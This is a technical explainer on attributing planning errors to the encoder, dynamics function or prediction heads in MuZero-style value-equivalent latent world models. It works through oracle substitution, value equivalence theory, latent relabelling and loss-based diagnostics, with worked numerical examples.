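# Attributing Errors in Value-Equivalent Latent World Models

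## Planning with a learned latent model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment from experience and then plans with it. Some of these models are value-equivalent, which means roughly that they predict rewards and values correctly but may be wrong about everything else. The best-known agent built on this idea is MuZero. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) showed that MuZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without access to their rules, and beat earlier agents on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

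When such an agent makes a bad move, the error could come from the network that encodes the screen, the network that predicts where an action leads, or the networks that estimate how good the result is. Attribution means assigning shares of the error to these parts. In many other agents, this can be done directly by replacing one learned part with the true one and measuring the improvement. That method fails for MuZero because of how its parts fit together.

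### Decision processes, values and search

A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent acting in an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the odds of each possible next state), and a reward for each step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows that policy, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1:

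$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

A Bellman update revises a guess at a policy's value function. The new guess for a state is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the old guess for the state that follows. With a reward of 2, γ = 0.9 and an old guess of 10 for the next state, the new guess is 11. The policy's true value function is the only function the update leaves unchanged.

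A tree search planner builds a tree of possible action sequences from the current state, uses a model to predict where each one leads, and carries the estimated values of the end points back to the start. Monte Carlo tree search, the variant MuZero uses, grows the tree one node at a time and mostly explores the branches that look promising so far.

### MuZero step by step

The encoder h turns the observations up to time t into a latent state, $z_t^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$, where the lower index counts real time steps and the upper index counts imagined steps. In Atari, the encoder's input is the last 32 screen frames and the 32 actions that led to them, and its output is 256 planes of 6 × 6 numbers, or 9,216 numbers.

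The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, $(r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k)$. The planner can repeat this for any number of steps by feeding each new latent state back into g with the next action. The latent state after k steps is an unrolled latent, computed without any new observations.

The prediction heads $f$ compute $(p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$ from any latent state $z^k$, where $p^k$ is the policy prior, a distribution over actions, and $v^k$ is a value estimate.

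The search puts these together. Each simulation starts at the root $z^0$ and walks down the tree, at every node taking the action a that maximises

$$Q(z,a) + p(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here Q is the average return from earlier simulations that took that action, N is the number of times they took it, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants (1.25 and 19,652). The second term is large for actions that have a high prior probability under the policy and that the search has seldom visited. When the walk reaches an action that has no node yet, one call to g creates the node and one call to f supplies its value and policy, without querying the environment. The search then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value at the end and updates Q and N along the same path. After 800 simulations in board games, or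 50 in Atari, the agent samples its real action from a distribution based on the visit counts at the root.

Training uses stored games. The encoder produces a latent for some moment t, g unrolls it for K steps with the actions that the agent really took, and f reads each latent on the way. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5. The loss is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},\, r_t^k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k},\, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\, p_t^k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

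The last term only keeps the network weights θ small. The reward target u is the reward that the environment really gave. The policy target π is the distribution over actions that the tree search produced at that later moment. The value target y is an n-step return:

$$y_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, the value target is the sum of n = 10 real rewards and a value estimate ν from the agent's own search. In board games, the value target is the final result, and there is no reward term. The reward target comes entirely from the environment and the policy target from the agent, while the Atari value target combines both sources.

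The loss does not compare latent states with true states, reconstruct the next screen, or match the unrolled latent $z_t^k$ to the latent that h would give for the observation k steps later. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, note that g learns only from predictions of future rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". A latent state can be any vector that the heads and later calls to g turn into good predictions.

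*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which also learns move probabilities and position values from self-play but is given the rules of the game. Its search uses the rules to compute the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves, and to stop at finished games and use their true results. MuZero's search replaces the computed position with a latent state predicted by g. It excludes illegal moves only at the root and can continue past the end of a game.

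AlphaZero searches using the rules of the game, so every node in its tree is a board position that anyone can check, and a bad move can never come from a wrong transition. MuZero replaces the rules with a learned dynamics function, g, and its nodes are blocks of numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues measured no loss of playing strength in Go. MuZero matched AlphaZero even with 10-second searches, about a hundred times longer than those in training. But the two agents were trained separately, each with its own value and policy networks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of g.

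### Oracle substitution

The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats the world model and the planner as separate roles and argues that conflating them obscures where failures originate. With this separation, the same planner can be run with different dynamics models. Oracle substitution is the extreme case, which replaces the learned dynamics with the environment's true dynamics.

In an invented example, an agent balances a pole on a cart. Its model predicts the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, the same four numbers the simulator keeps. With the learned dynamics, the agent earns an average return of 40. An experimenter then replaces the learned dynamics with the simulator's own, keeping the planner, its search budget and the reward function the same, and the return rises to 90. Errors in the dynamics were therefore lowering the agent's return by 50 points.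 If a perfect controller would earn 100, the remaining 10 points are lost to something else, perhaps a planning horizon that is too short.

*Modeling What Changes* (2026) tested one planner on pushing an object to within 5 cm of a goal, changing only the model it used. The planner solved every episode with the true simulator and none with either of two learned models. The planner was clearly good enough, so the failures came from the learned models. They failed because the planner was querying them about situations unlike their training data, and one of them predicted 5 to 10 cm of motion for objects that nothing had touched.

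Learned components can also be replaced with ground truth one at a time. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) started from a robot system that succeeded 83.33% of the time. Replacing the estimated velocity with the true one raised success to 92.33%, and then replacing the synthesised images with simulator-rendered ones raised it to 94.00%. The gains were nine points for velocity and under two for images, but they might differ if the images were replaced first. Similarly, the 50 points attributed to bad dynamics above depend on the planner used, since a planner that searches badly would gain less from true dynamics.

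Researchers can use the swap to answer different questions, depending on where they make it. Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, used planning with the simulator as the baseline for evaluating design choices in learned models on five simulated control domains. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) instead put the oracle inside the training loop to test whether perfect dynamics would fix the problems that researchers usually attribute to model error.

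### Why the swap fails in MuZero

All of these experiments require the true component to be compatible with the learned one. The simulator must be able to take the agent's output as input, and the rest of the agent must be able to use what the simulator returns.

Models that predict physical states pass this test easily, even for states that the model itself generated. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) loaded a model's predicted states into the physics simulator MuJoCo, using a function that sets the simulator's state, to find what would truly have happened next. The model's states lacked one quantity, but setting it to zero worked well enough. The simulator could handle almost any combination of state and action unless the numbers were abnormally large.

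Now try this with MuZero playing Breakout. The two functions have different inputs and outputs:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| True transition function | physical state, action | physical state |
| MuZero's g | latent state, action | latent state, predicted reward |

Suppose the search has reached an unrolled latent $z^1$ and the experimenter wants to know the true result of moving the paddle left. No function can load the latent's 9,216 numbers into the game. The experimenter can instead return the game to the real starting point and replay the actions, which produces the true next state, including the positions of the ball and paddle. But f cannot compute a value from that state, and g cannot continue the rollout from it, because both accept only latent vectors in the coordinates this particular network learned in training.

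There is also no fixed mapping between the two. Let φ be any reordering of the 256 planes in the latent state. Suppose a second agent's encoder applies h and then φ, its dynamics function undoes φ, applies g and then reapplies φ, and its heads undo φ before applying f. This agent makes the same predictions and plays the same moves as the original, but its latent vectors are different. The loss is also the same for every ordering, so it does not push two training runs towards the same one. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) compares four latent world models but does not compare latent errors between them, because their latent spaces are specific to each architecture.

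The obvious fix is to run the simulator and pass the observation it produces through h. This gives a vector that f accepts, so the search can use the true environment. Hamrick and colleagues ran such a search in trained MuZero agents, replacing the learned model with the simulator but keeping the learned policy and value. The median gain over the baseline across environments was only about 2 percentage points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but there the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. They also tried a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and relies on the value estimates. It performed very poorly even with the simulator, which suggests errors in the value head that a better transition function could not fix.

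So a swap is possible in MuZero, but it replaces more than g. Imagine that h overlooks an enemy in the corner of the screen. The unrolled latents will lack the enemy too, however good g is. In the simulator version h gets a fresh screen at every node and may well notice the enemy on the second or third. The score goes up, and an experimenter who credits the whole rise to the dynamics has blamed the wrong network. (Re-encoded latents are still the nearest thing to a true latent that anyone has.)

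In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) also removed the value head from the comparison by using random play inside the model to estimate values at the end points of the search. This gives a cleaner test of the learned model, with h, g and the reward prediction tested together, against the real environment.

What reality does still supply is this:

- Rewards. After any k actions that the agent really took, an experimenter can set the predicted reward beside the true one.
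- Returns. The rewards of a whole episode add up to a sample of the true value. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got reliable estimates by resetting a simulator to each recorded state, taking the recorded action and following the agent's policy to the end of the episode, 100 times over.
- Next observations. The log of a game has them for the actions taken, and a resettable simulator can produce them for any others.
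- Physical states, such as positions and velocities, where there is a simulator to read them from.

The list contains no true latent state, and every method of attribution for MuZero has to make do with some combination of these four.

### Other latent world models

Much of the relevant evidence comes from agents that also plan or learn in a latent space but train it differently.

TD-MPC2 is the closest to MuZero. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) built it for continuous control, such as moving simulated robot bodies, and trained it to predict rewards and values without reconstructing observations. Unlike MuZero's loss, its loss also includes the squared distance between the predicted latent and the encoder's latent for the next observation.

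DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), is further from value equivalence. Its world model learns to reconstruct the observation, to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to keep its predicted latents close to the encoded ones. The policy and value networks learn separately, from imagined trajectories.

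Joint-embedding models do not use rewards. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with two losses, neither of which trains for value equivalence. One teaches the model to predict the encoder's latent for the next frame. The other keeps the latents spread out like a Gaussian distribution, because otherwise the encoder could map every image to the same point and the model would predict it perfectly. The model plans by searching for actions that lead to a final latent close to the latent of a goal image.

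The difference shows up in an oracle substitution. In a joint-embedding model, the dynamics are trained to predict the encoding of the next observation, so encoding the true outcome gives the correct prediction. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the real environment in a latent planner that scores plans by their distance to a goal latent, keeping the search budget unchanged. The planner barely improved, and it did worse on one task. Its remaining failures came from the search, which had not found the good action sequences within its budget.

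## Value equivalence and what counts as an error

There is no true latent state to compare a MuZero latent with, so an error has to be defined by what the model computes. Under value equivalence, a model is correct if planning with it gives the same values as planning with the real environment would, even if its transitions are plainly false. This definition applies to the model as a whole. It doesn't determine which part of a faulty model is to blame, and in some cases that question has no answer.

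### The definition

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as a pair: an expected reward r(s,a) for every state and action, and a transition rule p(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state. Together with a policy π, the pair determines a Bellman update. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

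$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Write $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for the same update computed with the learned rewards and transitions. Now choose a set Π of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

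The next state enters this condition only through the inner sum, which is the average of v over the states the action might lead to. A model can therefore predict the wrong next states and still satisfy the condition, as long as that average is correct.

The set of policies and the set of functions express what the model is for. Grimm and colleagues suggest that in MuZero, the policies are the action sequences the agent takes and the functions are the outputs of the network's heads. They offer this as a conjecture about the algorithm's main idea and admit that it leaves out many details.

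### More policies and functions, fewer models

Adding a policy or function to the sets adds a condition that the model must satisfy, so the class of value-equivalent models can shrink but never grow. If the agent's network can represent the true model, that model belongs to every class, and it is the only member when the sets contain all policies and all functions. If the network cannot represent the true model, the class for those full sets is empty.

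Adding a function to $\mathcal{V}$ creates no new condition if it can be built by scaling and adding functions already in $\mathcal{V}$, because a model that averages those functions correctly also averages the combination correctly. Similarly, in a game with four actions, the four policies that each always take a single action are enough to cover every policy, because any policy is a mixture of them in each state.

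For a finite environment with known rewards, Grimm and colleagues put a number on the shrinkage. Take m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others. The set of transition tables that are value equivalent to the true one then has dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The dimension counts how many numbers one can still vary independently.

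With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition table has 20 rows, one for each state-action pair, and each row holds 10 probabilities, for a total of 200 numbers. Each row has to sum to one, so 180 of them are free. With two policies and five functions, the bound is 10 × (20 − 10) = 100. Two policies are enough to separate the two actions, so each function fixes one average in each row, and five functions give 100 equations. The bound is 200 minus these 100, without using the rule that rows sum to one. If no combination of the five functions is constant across states, that rule removes another 20 and leaves at most 80. With ten functions the bound reaches zero, and only the true table remains.

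A model can satisfy the value-equivalence conditions for five functions and still differ from the true environment in dozens of independent ways. None of these differences is an error under value equivalence.

Under the more familiar standard, how closely predicted next states match the real ones, a model that gives the wrong values can even score better than one that gives the right values. Suppose that from state 1 the environment stays put half the time and moves to state 2 half the time. A very limited model has one adjustable number θ, the probability of staying, and splits the remaining probability evenly between states 2 and 3. The best fit to the observed transitions is θ = 0.5, which sends the agent to state 3 a quarter of the time. If v is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, the true average of v at the next state is 0.5, but this model gives 0.25. Setting θ = 0 gives exactly 0.5, although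 the model then never predicts staying. Grimm and colleagues use a model of this form to prove that the best-fitting model may not be value-equivalent even when a value-equivalent one is available. Their experiments included a grid of four rooms and a pole-balancing task. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to fit transitions, especially when the models had little capacity.

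### An error that appears when the policy changes

Suppose an action always leads to a state M, which is worth 5 under the agent's current policy. The model instead predicts that the action leads to L, worth 0, half the time and to H, worth 10, the other half. The model's average is also 5, so a planner that chooses by value makes the same choice whether it uses the model or the true dynamics.

Then the agent learns a better way to play from H, and H's value rises to 14. L and M keep their old values. The action is still worth 5, but the model now predicts 7.

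The model did not change in the meantime. Compared with the environment's transitions, its transition probabilities were wrong from the start. Under value equivalence, it had no error for the old policy and has an error of 2 for the new one. The planner's choices can change just as suddenly. Suppose a second action leads to a state worth 6. Under the old policy, the model valued the first action at 5, so the planner correctly chose the second. Under the new policy, the model values the first action at 7, so the planner chooses it and gets only 5. An engineer who attributes the error to the most recent change will blame the policy, even though the policy improved.

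Many other policy changes would not have exposed the model's error. If the values of all three states had risen by one, to 1, 6 and 11, the model would have correctly predicted 6. Adding a constant to the old values creates no condition that the model did not already meet, but changing them to 0, 5 and 14 does. Whether the transition is wrong therefore depends on which policies are under consideration, and we need to specify them when judging a component.

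MuZero's dynamics function cannot split its prediction between L and H, because it returns a single latent for each latent and action. But the same averaging can happen in reverse, when the environment is random and the model is deterministic. If the real action leads to L or H with equal probability, g can return a latent that the value head reads as 5. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that a deterministic latent model can always match the expected value one step ahead if the state space is compact and connected, transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, the value function is continuous, and the encoder is continuous and one-to-one. Values then never jump, so if some states are worth 0 and others 10, some state is worth 5. The model can return that state's latent even if the real action never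 leads to that state. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it.

Voelcker and colleagues also show that losses of MuZero's type do not treat all value-equivalent models alike. Such a loss is the squared difference between the value at one sampled prediction and a target. On average, this adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the squared error of their mean. The model that predicts L or H when the truth is M is off by 5 every time, so it has a loss of 25 even though its average prediction is correct. Here the variance term rules out a false model. But when the environment really is random between L and H, the true model has an average loss of 50, while a model that always predicts M has a loss of 25. So when two models both have correct expected values, the less faithful one can have the lower loss.

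### Proper value equivalence

Planners look more than one step ahead, so it makes sense to compare models after several updates. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model order-k equivalent if k updates in a row give the same result in the model and the environment:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k_\pi v = \mathcal{T}^k_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

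The ordinary definition is the case k = 1. A higher order is generally a weaker requirement, because errors within the k steps can cancel. More exactly, if applying the updates to functions in $\mathcal{V}$ always gives functions in $\mathcal{V}$, the order-k class is contained in the order-K class whenever k divides K.

As k grows, the starting function v matters less and less, since each update shrinks its contribution by a factor of γ. In the limit only the value function of the policy remains, and the condition becomes

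$$\tilde{V}^\pi = V^\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

This is proper value equivalence, which requires choosing a set of policies but no longer a set of functions. A model satisfies this condition for a given policy exactly when applying the model's update once to the policy's true value function leaves that function unchanged.

Grimm and colleagues construct a model whose values are correct even though every transition is wrong. With two states and γ = 0.9, suppose the real environment moves from A to B with no reward and from B back to A with a reward of 19. The true values are then 90 for A and 100 for B. In the model, the agent never leaves the state it is in, and the rewards are also wrong, at 9 per step in A and 10 per step in B. The values are still correct, because 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 and 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. One update starting from v = 0 reveals the difference, since it gives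 0 at A in the environment and 9 in the model, but after two updates both give 17.1 at A.

Oracle substitution of either component alone makes this model's perfect values worse. Replacing only the transitions with the true ones changes the values to 94.7 and 95.3, both wrong by nearly 5. Replacing only the rewards changes them to 0 and 190. This happens because the two false components had compensated for each other. An experimenter who measures a component's error by the improvement from replacing it would get a negative error for both. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), which analyses an image-captioning system made of several learned parts, names non-monotonic error propagation as one reason blame is hard to assign in such systems.

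MuZero's training would normally penalize this particular model, because it predicts a reward of 9 when the real reward is 0. In board games, MuZero has no reward term, so training checks only values and policies.

### Diagonal moves and optimal plans

The Four Rooms experiment in *Proper Value Equivalence* shows the same thing in a trained model. The environment is a grid of 104 squares divided into four rooms. The agent chooses one of four directions, moves that way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 for entering the upper-right square. Grimm and colleagues trained models to be properly value equivalent, using a pool of 100,000 randomly generated policies. They then picked one model at random and sampled 5,000 paths through it under the environment's optimal policy.

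In the model, the agent often moves diagonally, which the real grid never allows. The model's values still match the environment's, so the impossible moves' effects on value must cancel out. These moves are errors if the model is used to predict the agent's path, but not if it is used only to choose actions.

If a feature of the state, such as a moving background, has no effect on any policy's value, a properly value-equivalent model can give it any behaviour, including freezing it. Ordinary value equivalence for all functions would require the model to predict the background correctly.

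If the set of policies is large enough, even this loose class excludes models that lead to bad plans. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly equivalent for all deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state, then an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. Suppose the model's best deterministic policy were not the best in the environment. Some other deterministic policy would then have a higher value there. Because the model gives both policies their true values, the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, which contradicts the assumption that the first was the model's best.

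Models in this class can still give wrong values for policies that randomise. Grimm and colleagues give a three-state example in which the model has the right value for every deterministic policy but not for one that picks its actions at random. This matters a little for MuZero, which samples its actions from the search's visit counts, because a model could support perfect planning and still give the wrong value for the policy the agent plays.

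The guarantee can also fail if the set omits a single policy. If that policy was the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and planning may then select a worse one. Four Rooms has 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, about 4 × 10⁶², which is too many to enforce or check the condition for each one. The bound that Grimm and colleagues derive for MuZero's loss covers only the agent's current policy, and He and colleagues found evidence that trained MuZero models are not fully value equivalent in practice.

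For attribution, this gives a usable definition of an error as the difference between the model's value and the environment's for a given situation and policy. But the definition does not locate the error. The diagonal moves were visible only because the model and the environment used the same 104 squares. Both papers by Grimm and colleagues take the states as given, and the earlier one leaves open whether value equivalence favours particular ways of representing them. MuZero learns its own states, so no one can spot a diagonal move by inspecting its latents.

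### Relabelling the latent space

A relabelling argument shows that little can be determined from the latents alone. It starts from the fact that MuZero acts only on the outputs of its networks. Neither the search formula nor the loss contains a distance between latents.

The second step extends the earlier argument about reordering planes. Let φ now be any invertible map on latents, so that every latent gets a new label and no two get the same one. The relabelled agent is

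$$h' = \varphi \circ h, \qquad g'(z,a) = \varphi\big(g(\varphi^{-1}(z),a)\big), \qquad f' = f \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

Here g stands for its latent output, and the predicted reward stays the same. If the two agents' latents correspond at one step, they correspond at the next, and so on for every step the planner simulates, so the predictions and moves are again identical.

*Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (Zhou, 2026) proves this for invertible linear maps and for a planner that samples action sequences and scores them with the model. Extending the result to any invertible map and to MuZero's tree search is an inference, but the same step-by-step argument applies.

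So distances between latents have no fixed meaning. Reordering the planes preserves these distances, but stretching one coordinate can change them. Suppose an unrolled latent misses the re-encoded latent by (3, 0) after one step and by (0, 4) after two. The second miss looks larger, 4 against 3. If we double the first coordinate everywhere and adjust h, g and f to match, the misses become 6 and 4. The first now looks larger, even though the agent plays every game exactly as before. Zhou uses such a stretch to show that a measure of how well latent distances are arranged can change while planning stays the same.

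Latent distance can still be informative in trained networks. A trained network has only one of the possible labellings, and its architecture and the penalty on large weights may favour some labellings over others. Zhou trained world models on six small tasks with a hidden factor, such as the location of a goal, and measured how badly latent distances matched differences in how the environment would respond to a set of tests. Even among models not trained to make the two match, a worse match went with worse planning, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This is only a correlation, and the relabelling result still rules out treating latent distance as an error in itself.

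The other finding is that some distances stay the same under relabelling. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, studied generative models, which decode latents into data. When they trained a model twice on the same gene-expression data, the two runs found similar clusters but placed them at different distances. They then proved that another kind of distance is the same for all models that fit the data equally well. This distance is the length of the shortest path between two latents, measured by how much the decoded output changes along the path. The proof assumes a smooth decoder that never maps two latents to the same output, along with some technical conditions.

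MuZero has no decoder for observations, but one can still compare two latents by the rewards, values and policies they lead to under the same sequences of actions. Relabelling the latents cannot change these outputs. However, they are less informative than a decoded image, since two very different positions can both have a value of 5.

### Two repairs for one error

A small example shows when we can justifiably say, without relying on distances, that g returned the wrong latent. For simplicity, let each latent be a single number.

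The agent takes an action, and the observation that follows has a true value of 5. The encoder maps that observation to latent 2, for which the value head correctly outputs 5. But during planning, g returned latent 3, for which the head outputs 9, so the predicted value is 4 too high.

One repair is to change g so that it returns 2. Another is to change the head so that it reads 5 at latent 3. Suppose that no real observation encodes to 3. Then the head's old reading of 9 was never of use for any real observation, and changing it does no harm. Both repaired agents predict 5, and both give the same values as before for every real observation. (The encoder offers a third repair if it can give the starting observation some other latent from which g leads to 2.)

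MuZero's loss does not train g to match the re-encoded latent, so returning 3 instead of 2 does not by itself put g at fault. Latent 3 could be a second label for the same situation, one that the value head has not learned to evaluate correctly. Repairing g may still be more practical because it may fix several errors at once, but that does not show that the error came from g. If the policy prior at latent 3 is also bad, or if further steps from 3 lead to more errors, repairing the value head corrects only one number and leaves the other errors in place.

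Now suppose that a real observation does encode to latent 3 and that this state is truly worth 9, so the head's output was correct. Changing that output to 5 would fix the planning error but give a real state the wrong value, since the head can return only one number for each latent. With the encoder fixed, only changing g corrects the error and leaves everything else intact, so g is at fault in this case.

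Relabelling the latents does not affect this verdict. It can change the distance between two latents, but not whether they are equal. So if g outputs the latent of the wrong real state under one labelling, it does so under every labelling.

The first situation also arises in language model editing, where researchers often edit a component and take the resulting change in a behaviour as evidence that the component produces it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit alone does not show that editing that component was necessary or the best option. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives a stronger counterexample, in which editing one attention head, a small unit within one layer, works as well as retraining the entire model, even though the behaviour is not localised there. The repair to MuZero's value head at latent 3 is the same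 sort of edit, because it works but reveals little about where the error began.

It can be unclear which component is to blame for an error, even when people can read what passes between components. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses a captioning system that described a picture as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The visual detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there, and the language component had then written an implausible sentence. Either component could have done better or made up for the other's mistake. The detector's output was a list of words, so crowdworkers could correct the mistakes of individual components, as they did in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. This method does not work for MuZero, because nobody can correct its latents by hand.

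### When blame is determinate

These cases suggest that, with the encoder held fixed, a wrong value at an unrolled latent can be attributed to a particular component to the extent that real observations determine what the head must output at that latent. This criterion is inferred from the argument above and is not a published result.

| What encodes to the unrolled latent | The head's reading there | Where the fault lies |
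|---|---|---|
| A real state with a different true value | Right for that state | g |
| The observation that really followed | Wrong | The head |
| No real observation | Wrong for the planned situation | Undetermined between g and the head |

The encoder h can also cause the errors in the first two rows. If h gives the same latent to two observations worth 5 and 9, no head can predict both values correctly. Similarly, if h doesn't encode the enemy in the corner of the screen, positions with and without the enemy share a latent, and g has to predict the same future for both. In such cases neither repair can succeed, and that failure is evidence that the error is in h.

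The conclusion that g is at fault depends on holding the encoder fixed. A retrained encoder could move the state worth 9 from latent 3 to latent 4, with g and the heads adjusted to treat 4 as they used to treat 3. Latent 3 would then be free, and the head could assign it a value of 5 without causing other errors. When all three networks train together, as they do in MuZero, there may be another solution in which g keeps its prediction and the encoder and heads change instead.

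The criterion also requires an exact match, which will almost never occur among vectors of 9,216 numbers. Checking whether a real observation encodes to a nearby vector is unreliable because relabelling can change distances. A better test is to repair the head and measure the damage to its predictions for real observations. This damage is measured in points of value, which relabelling doesn't change. The result still depends on the head and the method of repair, since a very flexible head could change its output at 3 without changing it at 3.0001. With real networks, determinacy is therefore a matter of degree, and large damage is stronger evidence against blaming the head than small damage is for blaming it.

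True values also depend on the policy, as the example with L, M and H showed. The real state at latent 3 is worth 9 only if the agent plays a certain way from there. If the agent gets worse at playing that position and its value falls to 5, the conflict disappears and the head can output 5 for both, even though g has not changed.

Finally, the answer depends on which observations count. The agent's stored games contain only a small part of what it could observe, so an unrolled latent that matches no stored position may match one the agent has yet to reach. An error that cannot be attributed now can be attributed to g once the agent meets a state that encodes to latent 3 and turns out to be worth 9.

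## What the training losses reveal

MuZero's training already produces separate reward, value and policy losses at every unroll step, so an engineer can plot them without running a new experiment. If the value loss is low at step 0 and climbs by step 5, a reasonable first guess is that the encoder and value head are sound and the dynamics function is at fault. That guess can be badly wrong, because in some simple problems the true dynamics have a higher loss than false ones, and in others the value head learns wrong values even though every transition is right.

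### Reading the losses by head and step

At step 0 the heads take a latent straight from the encoder, so their predictions don't depend on g. In Atari, though, a high value loss at this step doesn't fully rule out an error in g, because part of the value target comes from the search, which uses g. If errors in g make the search's value estimate wrong, the target is wrong too, and the loss can be high even when the value head is right.

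From step 1 onwards, every prediction depends on all three networks. A loss that grows with k may come from g, but it may also come from the heads, which can predict poorly from unrolled latents that no real observation produces. It may also come from the encoder. If h leaves an enemy out of the latent, the omission may not affect the reward prediction until the enemy reaches the player three steps later. The loss may also grow when no network is at fault, because in a random environment even the best possible model usually predicts step 5 less accurately than step 1.

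The policy loss is even weaker evidence. Its target comes from the search, so the loss is low whenever the prior and the search agree, even on a bad move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that g has no explicit target of its own.

### A bound on the model's error

There is still a good theoretical reason to think that low losses mean a good model. In their paper on proper value equivalence, Grimm and colleagues bound the model's error by the sum of two terms, one for the value function and one for the model. Let v be the agent's current value estimate, and let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute difference over all states. Then for any numbers of updates k and n,

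$$\lVert V^\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k_\pi V^\pi \rVert \;\le\; (\gamma^k + \gamma^n)\,\underbrace{\lVert V^\pi - v \rVert}_{\epsilon_v} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert \mathcal{T}^n_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k_\pi v \rVert}_{\epsilon_{ve}}$$

The left side is zero exactly when the model gives the policy its true values. The proof goes from $V^\pi$ to $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k_\pi V^\pi$ in three steps. First, n environment updates leave the true value function $V^\pi$ unchanged, and applying them to v instead changes the result by at most $\gamma^n \epsilon_v$, because each update shrinks differences by a factor of γ. Second, switching from n environment updates to k model updates changes the result by at most $\epsilon_{ve}$. Third, replacing v with $V^\pi$ changes it by at most $\gamma^k \epsilon_v$.

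The upper bound limits only the total error, so its separate terms for the value head and the model need not equal their shares of that error. For example, in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the true value is 10. Suppose the value estimate is still 0, with k = 1 and n = 2.

- With a perfect model, two environment updates give 1.9 and one model update gives 1. The model term is therefore 0.9, and the value term is 1.71 × 10 = 17.1. The bound is 18, while the model's actual error is 0.
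- With a false model that predicts a reward of 1.9, one model update also gives 1.9. The model term is now 0, although the model's actual error is 0.9.

So the term that seems to measure the model's error is zero for the false model and positive for the perfect one. MuZero's separate reward loss would detect this particular mistake. The perfect model's term would also be zero if v were correct or if k and n were equal. But MuZero's value targets include n real steps beyond the point the model has reached, and v is far from correct early in training.

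### From the bound to MuZero's loss

Grimm and colleagues use this inequality to show that minimising MuZero's loss also limits its proper-value-equivalence error. They first simplify the loss by using squared errors instead of cross-entropy, leaving out the policy loss, and assuming that the search's value estimates equal those of the value head.

The derivation starts from the fact that an average squared error is at least the square of the average error. This lets them replace noisy returns and rewards with their expected values. They then discard every value term except those at steps 0 and K. Finally, they apply the inequality above with n + K environment updates and K model updates, and show that the remaining loss terms cover its right side. The result is

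$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\ell] \;\ge\; \lVert V^\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^K_\pi V^\pi \rVert_d^2, \qquad C = a\,(a + K + 2), \qquad a = \frac{\gamma^K(\kappa + \gamma^n)}{1 - \gamma^n}$$

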